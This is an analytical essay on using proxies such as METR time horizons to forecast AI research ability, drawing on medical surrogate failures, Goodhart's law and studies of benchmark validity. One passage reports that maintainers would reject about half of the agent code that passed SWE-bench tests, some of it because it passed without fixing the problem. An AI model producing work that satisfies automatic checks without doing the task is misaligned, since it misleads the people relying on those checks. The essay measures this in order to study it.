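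The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a case of a surrogate that failed. Some patients have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that suppressing these would prevent sudden deaths. The investigators randomly assigned 1,498 patients to encainide, flecainide, or a placebo. All of these patients had irregular beats that a drug could suppress, so the drugs did work on the surrogate.

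NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs even increased deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which they were supposed to prevent, with 43 such deaths among patients on the drugs and 16 among those on placebo.

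CAST is one of several examples. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists fluoride treatment, which made bones denser but increased the number of fractures, and hormone replacement therapy, which improved blood fats but led to more heart attacks. In each case, researchers had a plausible explanation linking the surrogate to the outcome.

### Association across patients and across trials

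A surrogate can accurately predict which patients will do better without showing which treatments are better. Suppose that patients whose tumours disappear before surgery live two years longer on average than the rest, and a new drug raises the share of such patients from 20% to 40%. If the disappearance itself prolongs life, the drug adds 0.4 years to average survival. If tumours disappear mainly in patients who already had milder disease, and the drug clears some visible tumours without affecting the disease elsewhere in the body, it may add nothing. Data from before the new drug would show the same two-year difference in both cases.

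Researchers tell these cases apart by comparing randomised trials. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on survival. If treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on survival, the surrogate is useful for judging a new treatment.

The two kinds of evidence can conflict, as they do in lung cancer. *Standardizing pCR/MPR Assessment in NSCLC After Neoadjuvant Therapy* describes a meta-analysis of patients who received drugs before surgery. Patients with little or no living tumour left at surgery survived much longer, but treatments that left more patients with no living tumour did not consistently improve survival by a corresponding amount. Survival without the cancer returning or getting worse was a better guide to overall survival, which makes sense because it is a later step towards that outcome.

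*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* quotes the statisticians Fleming and DeMets, "a correlate does not a surrogate make", and gives three reasons why a correlate can fail as a surrogate. A treatment can affect survival without going through the surrogate, other factors can influence both the surrogate and survival, and doctors can change a patient's later treatment because of the surrogate. *Pathological complete response and long-term outcomes after neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer* illustrates the third reason with patients treated from 2012 to 2021. Those with no cancer left at surgery did better, but doctors now have effective further treatments for patients who do have some left, so the size of the difference may have changed.

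In AI, models correspond to patients, and changes in how developers build them, such as adding more reinforcement learning, correspond to treatments. A correlation across models shows that those with longer horizons also tend to be better at research. This is weaker evidence than finding that changes that lengthen horizons more also improve research ability more. Developers rarely publish experiments that isolate one such change, and a new model usually differs from the last in several ways. But a forecaster can still compare successive models, or models that developers trained with different emphases.

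### A hypothetical with two abilities

The following numbers are invented. Suppose research output equals the lesser of two abilities: execution (writing code, running experiments) and judgement (choosing what to investigate and interpreting the results). In symbols,

output = min(execution, judgement)

Both abilities start at 0 and rise by 1 unit a year for five years, so output also rises by 1 unit a year, and execution predicts it perfectly. Then developers find a training method that suits checkable tasks. Execution now rises by 3 units a year, while judgement still rises by 1.

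| Year | Execution | Judgement | Output | Output forecast from execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 11 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

After two years, the forecast gain is 6 and the real gain is 2. Execution is a component of research and its measured rise of 6 is accurate, but it is no longer the ability that limits output.

More data from the first five years would not have helped the forecaster, because execution and judgement always rose together, so even the year-on-year changes matched perfectly. The problem would have shown up only if somebody had raised execution alone. For example, a model built in year 3 with an execution of 5 and a judgement of 3 would have had an output of 3. That result would have given the forecaster an early warning and been better evidence than dozens of models that fit the trend.

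The size of the error also depends on the level of judgement, which can't be read from the record. Suppose judgement had been 3 units higher all along. Execution would then have been the lesser ability in all five years, and output would have been the same as in the table. But in year 7 execution would be 11, judgement 10 and output 10, a gain of 5 instead of 2.

The example deliberately makes the extreme assumption that better execution adds nothing to output once judgement is the limit. In real research, cheap and fast experiments can make up for some poor judgement, because a researcher who can test many ideas doesn't need to choose among them as well. If output were the average of execution and judgement, the real gain after two years would be 4. Execution would still overpredict output, but by much less.

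### Six tests for a proxy

The medical cases and the hypothetical suggest what a forecaster should look for before using a time horizon or an ECI score to predict autonomous research, wealth production or self-improvement.

- The proxy predicts outcomes that nobody had seen when the forecaster made the prediction. A formula fitted to past data can always look good. Epoch AI did check its formula for time horizons on models it had held back, but the outcome was still a benchmark result.
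- Changes in the proxy match changes in the target. If horizons double in one year and quadruple in the next, the forecaster should see a larger gain in the target in the second year, after allowing for any delay.
- The proxy predicts better than the release date alone. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a calendar predicts quite well. Suppose two developers release models in the same month, one with a horizon of two hours and the other with eight. If the second is no better at real research, the horizon has added nothing to the date. Some of the agreement between capability scores and time horizons may come from the calendar in this way.
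- The link is stable across developers and training methods. A medical surrogate can meet Prentice's criteria for one treatment and fail them for another, so a link found in models from one company, or from before reinforcement learning became so important, may not apply to others.
- The link survives when people optimise for the proxy. Developers choose training data and methods partly by their effect on benchmark scores, and a proxy that worked while nobody paid attention to it may stop working.
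- The link holds beyond the observed range. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and many forecasts concern work that takes months or years.

A forecaster can apply the third of these tests with a spreadsheet. Nobody can confirm the last one in advance, so the best available substitute is to check whether the link between the proxy and the target held each time models reached a new range in the past.

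A proxy that fails in one setting may still work in another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors overgeneralized CAST's result by applying it to many other kinds of heart disease, since the trial covered only patients between six days and two years after a heart attack. Similarly, an AI proxy that fails to predict income might still predict research, or vice versa.

### Optimising for the METR plot

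Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it their goal. This can happen because a developer raises the score without raising the ability, as when a student memorises the answers, or because the developer improves only the part of the ability that the test covers, as in the hypothetical above.

The critic who counted only 14 mid-length tasks in METR's original suite thinks that training on similar problems and a general focus on the tested skills could both affect the time horizon. The critic notes that many of the mid-length tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering, which companies want models to be good at anyway. OpenAI had openly made these skills a priority for its coding models. METR may therefore be measuring the skills that developers train hardest, so progress on its tasks may be faster than progress elsewhere.

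A developer's training choices can also shorten a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, but on none of the six between two and four hours, and its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. Most of those six were cybersecurity puzzles, and the critic suspects that Anthropic had held back on training this skill because it is dangerous. If so, a safety decision shortened the horizon, and the length of the tasks had little to do with it.

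The same critic also claimed, more broadly, that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's use of a logistic curve. The critic argued that once you assume the curve, a new model that solves one more task will appear to continue the trend. Two replies answer most of this. First, the trend depends on when the new model appears, so a model that came out three years later and solved only one more task would fall well below the line. Second, a METR employee, speaking for himself, pointed out that quite different curves produce the same exponential growth on these tasks.

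Defenders also reply that the trend does not depend on 14 tasks, since it covers six years and tasks that take from seconds to many hours, and other datasets show exponential growth too. This is a good reply to the claim that a little targeted training created the whole trend, but a weaker one to the worry about skills that developers train hardest. Most of the other datasets are also benchmarks, and developers try to improve on many of them at once.

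METR's check, which leaves out tasks with published solutions, shows whether models memorised answers, but not whether developers trained them on similar problems. A better check would be to write new tasks of the same lengths on topics that developers had not emphasised. If models did equally well on those, the training would have improved a general ability. Also, if METR's tasks were a fair sample of the work people want done, training on similar problems would do no harm, because it would improve the target too.

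### From measurement to what matters

A different objection applies even if nobody optimises for the proxy. One critic, who compares AI benchmarks with exams and IQ tests, points out that interpreting a score takes two inferences. The first is from the measurement to the quantity measured, for example from answers on a maths test to skill at answering maths questions. The second is from that quantity to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics.

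Both steps can be approximate if we only want to know who is better. A student who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who gets 4. But we can't conclude that the first student is 50% better, or that the gap in ability between them is twice the gap between students who score 4 and 3. Both steps must be almost exact to support claims about how much better someone is, or about whether progress is speeding up.

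A 100-metre time directly measures running speed, so someone who runs the distance in half the time is twice as fast. When a football coach uses the same time to judge how good a player is, it is only a proxy. Faster players are better, other things being equal, but doubling a player's speed does not double the player's ability.

For AI, the first step is a problem for the ECI. The number of points between two models depends on an assumed S-shaped curve, and other curves could fit the scores about as well while stretching or squeezing the scale. Time horizons do better at first, because hours are a real unit with a meaningful zero. But treating them as a direct measure of capability leads to strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12, so the gain of about 7 hours between two successive versions would count as a greater advance than everything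 from the invention of the computer to Claude Opus 4.5.

Usefulness may grow much more slowly than horizons. Someone who worked on METR's task suite would not be surprised if doubling the horizon made people only about 1.2 times as fast as before on tasks much longer than the horizon. Users would have to step in half as often, but they would have twice as much unfamiliar code to understand each time. If every doubling had this effect, ten doublings would increase horizons about a thousandfold and people's speed about sixfold.

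The objection weakens statements about the amount of progress more than forecasts of a date. If a forecaster expects AI to automate research once its horizon reaches one month, the forecast can hold even if capability isn't proportional to hours, as long as the horizon keeps growing at a predictable rate and one month is the right threshold. But choosing one month is itself a claim about the second step, and nobody has observed a model at that horizon to check it.

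### Extrapolating without a known mechanism

Nobody can yet explain in detail why training makes time horizons grow as fast as they do, or how that growth should lead to research or wealth. People disagree about whether forecasters can justifiably extrapolate the trend anyway.

The case for trusting a proxy without knowing why it works is that useful prediction often comes before explanation. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that a century of research has produced no consensus on the origin of the general factor in human intelligence, although the factor describes differences between people well. Thermometers were useful long before physicists understood heat. A convincing mechanism can also mislead. Doctors had one for suppressing irregular heartbeats, but the CAST trial found more deaths among treated patients, and its investigators could not explain them.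 On this view, a forecaster should trust a long record of successful predictions more than a plausible explanation, and should not expect a steady trend to break without a specific reason.

The case against is that these proxies have mostly predicted well within a familiar range. A vocabulary test can rank people who resemble those in earlier studies, but it doesn't show what someone far more intelligent than any of them could do. Early users of thermometers could also check them against fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, and AI has few equivalents. Most importantly, forecasters who know the mechanism linking a proxy to its target can tell which changes would break the link. AI developers introduce new training methods all the time, and without knowing the mechanism, forecasters can't tell whether a new method will improve both the proxy and the target.

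I would put the boundary according to what the record already covers.

Forecasters can extrapolate a short way from a proxy even if they don't know why it predicts the target, as long as conditions resemble those in which it has already worked. The time-horizon trend has some record of this kind, because it continued when, around 2024, developers moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That is a reason to expect the trend to continue through another change of method, but it isn't evidence that AI's ability to do research, create wealth or improve itself will grow at the same pace. Forecasters need to observe each of those capabilities directly.

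## Whether human time measures difficulty for an AI

A time horizon converts an AI's ability into hours of human work. The conversion depends on two assumptions: tasks that take people longer are also harder for AIs, and each doubling of length adds about the same amount of difficulty.

A horizon can grow fast because models are improving fast or, if the second assumption fails, because length has little to do with difficulty. Suppose a new model succeeds on 65% of the tasks at its predecessor's 50% horizon, a gain of about 0.6 in the log-odds of success. On METR's tasks, doubling the length typically lowers the log-odds by about 0.6, so the new model's horizon is twice as long. If each doubling lowered the log-odds by only 0.1, the same gain would offset six doublings and make the horizon 64 times as long. If length made no difference, a model would have the same success rate at every length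 and therefore no horizon.

In METR's original suite, tasks that take humans longer tend to be harder for models. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for roughly 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. Other factors also affect difficulty, and some of them affect different models in similar ways. When one model did worse on a task than its length would predict, other models tended to as well, with an average correlation of 0.38.

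In one of their experiments, human time and AI difficulty moved in opposite directions. The task was to find a fact in a collection of research files. The researchers gave the files and folders meaningless names and stopped telling people and models which report to look in. Human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file used a slightly different name, and guessed. With vaguer instructions, it searched more widely.

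### A curve in place of the straight line

METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption using METR's public results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

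log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI's ability, β is a slope that all the AIs share, and f is the curve that converts human time into difficulty. f can stay flat or rise as tasks get longer, but it can't fall. METR had already tried fitting a separate spline for each AI, but these did not predict better than straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian think a single shared curve works better.

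They also fitted a second version that estimates each task's difficulty, because two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It accounts for similarities within task families and for how consistently AIs behave. When an AI attempts a task several times, it either always succeeds or always fails in 83% of cases, while the straight-line method predicts about 60%. Repeated attempts at one task therefore provide less information than METR's method assumes.

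The researchers tested the curve on results they had not used to fit it. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both versions of the curve scored better in all 12 than a straight line with a shared slope, which had beaten METR's standard method in 11.

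Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the curves nearly match the straight line, so the new method hardly changes estimates for recent frontier models.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's 30-minute tasks are, on average, hardly more difficult for AIs than its 2-minute ones. Raising the true horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

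The human times may be part of the cause. METR's contractors spent a large part of many short tasks reading instructions and working out how to submit. If one short task took longer than another for that reason, the recorded times don't show which task is harder.

### Horizons or abilities?

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with the ability scores, α, from their second version. Ability scores have no natural unit, so the researchers stretched and shifted the scale to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from the new method did.

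This is because an AI's ability score depends on its results on every task, and the flat stretch covers only some of the tasks. METR's straight line runs through that stretch but still roughly fits the suite as a whole. METR's published horizons are therefore close to a measure of overall ability on the suite, in minutes.

This supports METR's trend more than it supports the units. Equal distances on the published chart correspond to roughly equal gains in ability, even between 2 and 30 minutes. But if an AI's horizon on the chart is 10 minutes, the task length at which it actually succeeds half the time may be quite different. The R² is also less impressive than it looks, because both sets of numbers come from the same test results and the researchers chose the scale that made them agree best.

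The comparison also helps explain the exponential growth, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. Ability scores have risen by roughly the same amount each year, and converting them into hours turns these equal gains into doublings. Nobody knows how the conversion works beyond METR's longest tasks. If month-long tasks are barely harder for AIs than week-long ones, a small improvement could take the horizon from a week to a month. If month-long tasks are much harder, horizons could grow more slowly even while ability rises as fast as before.

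The researchers propose five questions for anyone who wants to express AI ability in hours or some other outside unit:

1. Do the tasks represent real ones, so that solving them shows the ability that people care about?
2. Is one number for each task's difficulty and one for each AI's ability enough to predict success?
3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and have researchers measured it well?
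4. Does human time predict which tasks are hard for AIs?
5. Does difficulty rise with human time in the same way at every length?

Nguyen and Fithian assume the answer to the first three questions is yes and test only the last two. They find that human time predicts difficulty well across the whole suite, but poorly among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. The three untested assumptions matter most to anyone applying METR's results to other work.

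### Mathematics, computer use, driving and video

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks outside METR's own suite. Where results were available for tasks of different difficulty, METR fitted a curve as usual. Where there was only an overall score, it assumed a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

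Contest mathematics, difficult science questions and competitive programming all gave horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. METR's own tasks fell in the middle of this group.

Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an agent operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking. They were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. That lag is consistent with the gap in length, since a factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which take 21 to 27 months at one doubling every four months.

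Some of the gap may come from a narrow weakness in using a mouse. In a sample of failures on OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, more than 75% involved inaccurate clicks. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's code, so clicking may not be the whole problem.

Self-driving is the clearest example of a different growth rate. METR used reports of how far Tesla cars travelled before the driver had to take over, and estimated a doubling time of about 20 months.

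Questions about long videos are not much harder for an AI than questions about short ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video often takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video.

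To check whether the long videos just contain more irrelevant material, METR used another benchmark, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Doubling the length of the relevant part lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero. METR therefore does not calculate a horizon for video. It leaves out a benchmark if more than half the models have slopes below 0.25 per doubling.

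A person can skip through an hour-long video and answer a question about it in a few minutes. The video's length therefore doesn't measure how long the task takes a person, which weakens the video result as evidence about human time.

The similar growth rates elsewhere also warrant some caution, partly because many of the human times are rough. For one mathematics benchmark, the researcher timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. Benchmark designers may also choose subjects where they expect progress soon. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

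### Freelance prices and office work

SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance software jobs from the hiring site Upwork, with the prices clients paid. METR reports that o1's success was not significantly related to price, although the jobs seem similar to other realistic software tasks. This is unexpected, since more expensive jobs would presumably take longer and be harder for an AI. In its January 2026 note, METR calls price a decent proxy for an engineer's hours and does not explain the result.

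Price may be a poor guide to hours, since clients also pay for urgency or rare skills. If so, the benchmark provides little evidence about human time. Either way, a forecaster can't measure how expensive a job AI can do and extrapolate from that. METR suggests instead tracking the share of the total payment that a model earns.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, with human times for thousands of ordinary work tasks. The researchers took tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and wrote up to two specific examples of each. The final set has 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

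Five of 41 language models attempted each example. People with experience of the work estimated how long it takes and rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. A rating of 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits. The models' answers met this standard 60% of the time, were at least as good as an average worker's 49.7% of the time, and were better than an average worker's 27% of the time.

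Longer tasks were only slightly harder. The log-odds of success were 0.27 lower for tasks that took ten times as long, equivalent to a drop from 60% to about 53.4%. When the researchers fitted the same type of curve to METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, four times as much.

The slope also varied by type of job. In about half of the 22 job families, the data show no clear relationship between length and success. A few examples:

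| Job family | Usable without edits | Average human time | Change in log-odds for ten times the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 0.07 (not significant) |

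In METR's units, the overall slope is about 0.08 per doubling, far below METR's limit of 0.25, so a horizon calculated from these data would mean very little. Mertens and colleagues still calculate that the length of task frontier models complete at a fixed success rate doubles every 2.7 months. That is faster than most of METR's estimates, mainly because the slope is so shallow. With the slope they found in METR's data, the same improvement per year would give a doubling time of about ten months.

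The researchers therefore prefer to track success rates. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, frontier models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. New models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, so the researchers compare progress to a rising tide. If progress continues at the same pace, which they consider a fast scenario, they expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030.

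Mertens and colleagues consider several explanations for why the slope is so much shallower than METR's. METR's suite contains very short tasks that AI almost always completes, but leaving them out only reduces the effect in METR's data from 1.08 to 0.99. Workers may have misjudged the times, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. The researchers suspect that the type of task matters more, because METR's tasks usually have a definite right answer and office work often doesn't.

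Subject matter alone probably does not explain the shallow average slope, since the slope for computer and mathematical jobs is almost as shallow. I think the format of the study is a more likely cause. Each example contained all the information needed, and the models replied with no more than 700 words of text. They did not open files, operate software or consult a colleague. Someone who spends 20 hours on a computing task may spend most of that time on those activities, so the models may have done only the last part of a long job.

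The word limit probably did not make the slope shallower. If anything, it should have hurt the models most on long tasks, and 84% of the answers were under 600 words. But the study does not show that models can do 20-hour jobs almost as reliably as one-hour jobs when they have to find the information and make the necessary changes themselves.

### Messier tasks

METR's own tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect of this tidiness by scoring the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, with one point for each factor that applies. The factors include whether the agent has to coordinate with others in real time, whether the environment changes while it works, whether a mistake is irreversible and whether the agent gets feedback on how well it is doing.

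The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Models did worse on messier tasks even after allowing for task length. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But models improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates in both halves rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

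This is the best evidence that a forecaster can use METR's growth rate even where its horizons are too long. It covers more than two years and compares tasks from the same suites. Its main limitation is that the tasks span a narrow range of messiness. A task that scores five points may be "messy" by METR's standard and still be much tidier than a research project, and the growth rate could differ for work that scores ten or twelve.

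The researchers also chose factors they expected to be difficult for the models of the time. The measured effect could therefore be too large for those models and less useful for predicting how later ones perform.

### Newcomers and experienced staff

Human time also depends on who does the task. On the issues from METR's own software project, described earlier, AI success matched the contractors' times, not the much shorter times of the maintainers, who already knew the code.

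One issue required adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed all of about 30 attempts. By the maintainer's time, this was an easy task that the models should usually have completed, but by the contractor's time it was near or beyond the limit of what they could do.

However, the models and the contractors struggled with different things. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools and techniques, while the models knew these but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. Contractor time may therefore have predicted AI success in this small sample without reflecting what makes such work hard for an AI. As models get better at working with large codebases, contractor time could stop predicting their success.

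The choice of whose time to measure can also change how fast horizons appear to grow. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. Annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues used these estimates to calculate horizons, which doubled about every 70 days for models from late 2023 and 2024. On METR's own tasks, horizons doubled every 143 days for models from 2024.

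METR then paid contractors to do six of the SWE-bench issues. The two that annotators had put at one to four hours took between two and three hours, as expected. The four they had put at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so the estimates for easy issues were often much too short for newcomers.

Weak models mostly solve easy issues, so the short time estimates for those issues made the models' horizons look shorter and later growth look faster. Claude 3 Opus's horizon was 7.8 times shorter on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks, while o1's was slightly longer on SWE-bench Verified.

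### Code that passes tests and code that people would use

A human reviewer may reject code that passes every automatic test, for example because it is hard to maintain. Two METR studies measured how much test results and reviewers' judgments differ.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on issues from open-source projects. There were 18 tasks from two large projects, according to PulseAugur's *METR research finds AI agents struggle with code quality beyond automated tests*, which reprints part of METR's summary. The model passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

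METR also reviewed each submission for missing core functions, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting problems and other faults in the code, and counted it as ready to use only if it had none of these. Agents often wrote code that worked but that a maintainer couldn't use without changes. METR tested only 18 tasks, so how often this happens is uncertain.

The larger study is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. METR had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review changes by five models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, along with the original human-written changes. The three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

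The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers don't always accept the original human changes. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, some rejections were for poor style or damage to other parts of the code, but a considerable number were for basic errors, where the agent's code passed the tests without fixing the problem.

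METR does not conclude that the agents cannot write acceptable code. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would receive the reviewer's comments and try again. Some of the rejected changes might need only a few more minutes of work. But someone has to spend time reviewing them, which reduces the benefit of using the AI.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check one particular change. When used in a benchmark, such tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. Human review and automatic tests therefore disagree in both directions, though METR's study found that the tests were too lenient overall.

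The effect on horizons depends on which tasks the rejected code comes from. Suppose review lowers the log-odds of success by 1.1 at every task length, which turns a 50% success rate into 25%. If the log-odds fall by 0.4 to 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the 50% horizon becomes about 3.6 to 6.7 times shorter, but its growth rate stays the same. If reviewers instead reject half of the passing solutions at every length, no model can exceed a 50% success rate, however easy the task, so a model would have no 50% horizon until its code improved.

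The gap may also be growing. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of the METR study, mentions weaker evidence that code quality as judged by maintainers is improving more slowly than test scores. If so, the growth rate on automatically scored tasks overstates how fast AI is getting better at writing code that people would accept.

### When the level or the slope carries over

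The level of METR's horizon applies to work that resembles its tasks, which means self-contained software work that only has to pass automatic tests, with human time measured as the time a skilled newcomer would need. Someone deciding whether to give an isolated bug to an AI or to a freelancer can take a three-hour horizon fairly literally.

If other work is harder for AIs by a roughly constant factor, their time horizon on that work will be shorter but will grow at the same rate. Knowing the growth rate is often enough to forecast a distant date. Kwa and colleagues calculate that if o1's horizon were half as long on the target work as on METR's tasks, a one-month horizon would arrive only 0.6 years later, compared with 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

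Knowing whether the factor is constant is therefore more useful than knowing its exact size. To find out, forecasters need to compare the same two kinds of work across several generations of models. The comparison of messier and tidier tasks does this best, within its limited range. The result for visual computer use is promising but depends on very few benchmarks. There is not yet enough evidence to assume a constant factor for code that maintainers would accept.

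Neither the level nor the slope of a time-horizon trend applies to another domain if longer tasks there are not consistently harder, or if progress there has a different pace, as in self-driving. Where task length hardly affects difficulty, it is better to track the success rate directly, even though it can't rise above 100%. Forecasters could also look for a property that predicts difficulty better than time. Nguyen and Fithian suggest this may be necessary in robotics.

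Software tasks that take a month or more could fall into any of these cases. They may be harder for AIs in the way the current trend implies, but they also tend to involve more context, more collaboration and vaguer standards of success than METR's longest tasks.

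## Whether short tasks and transformative capabilities share one continuum of skill

Forecasters who date transformative AI from time horizons usually assume that fixing a bug and running a research programme draw on the same abilities, and that research just needs more of them. This skill-continuum hypothesis makes three claims:

- Success at short tasks and at the target capabilities depends on the same ability, or on several abilities that rise together.
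- The target capabilities lie further along the same scale, so an AI that keeps getting better at short tasks will eventually reach them.
- The scale is regular enough for a forecaster to convert progress on short tasks into progress towards the target.

If the first two claims are true, transformative AI will arrive as long as progress continues. Predicting when it will arrive also requires the third claim to be true.

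### Ngo's t-AGI

An early version of the idea comes from Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, two years before METR's paper. Ngo, an AI researcher, calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The AI can take as long as it likes. He gives examples for each level:

| t | What a t-AGI would do better than most experts |
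|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia questions, recognise objects in images |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, look up facts |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, write short articles, diagnose patients |
| 1 day | Negotiate business deals, review scientific papers, run experiments |
| 1 month | Found a startup, write an operating system, make new scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Nearly everything |

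Ngo expects task length to matter for several reasons. The longer an AI works on something, the less its situation resembles its training examples. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can collect less data.

In 2023 he guessed, very roughly, that t would grow tenfold every 18 months. That means doubling every 165 days, the rate METR later measured on its original suite for models released from 2023 on. The match is impressive, but METR's tasks mostly involve software, while a t-AGI has to outperform people at most kinds of cognitive work.

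Ngo expects AI to become capable of different one-month tasks closer together in time than people would otherwise think, though not all at once. It is hard to say whether the evidence so far supports this. In 2025, for example, METR's time horizons for visual computer use were far shorter than those for software and mathematics, but they lagged by only about two years.

### Long tasks as chains of short ones

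The simplest argument for a continuum is that a long task is a series of short ones. If so, an AI that makes fewer mistakes on short tasks will also complete longer ones, without any new kind of skill.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this into a formula. Suppose that for every minute of work a human would need, the AI has the same probability q of avoiding a fatal mistake, and that one fatal mistake ruins the whole task. The probability of completing a task of t minutes is then

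S(t) = q^t

At the 50% horizon, T₅₀, this probability is one half, so q = 2^(−1/T₅₀). Substituting this for q gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

The 50% horizon therefore works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Ord uses the formula to explain why an AI that can do one day's work may not be able to do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

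The formula also predicts that every model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, because setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t/T₅₀ = log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. But Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for that model.

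METR later corrected its 50% horizons. If Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon stayed the same, the correction would raise the ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons to about 0.12 at most. The models in METR's original paper also had ratios below 0.32, mostly between 0.17 and 0.25.

A low ratio doesn't prove that the failure rate changes during a task. Ord pointed out in a footnote that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Suppose an AI has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes and its 50% horizon is about three hours. The ratio is 0.22, even though the failure rate is constant within every task.

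In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord changed his mind about the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

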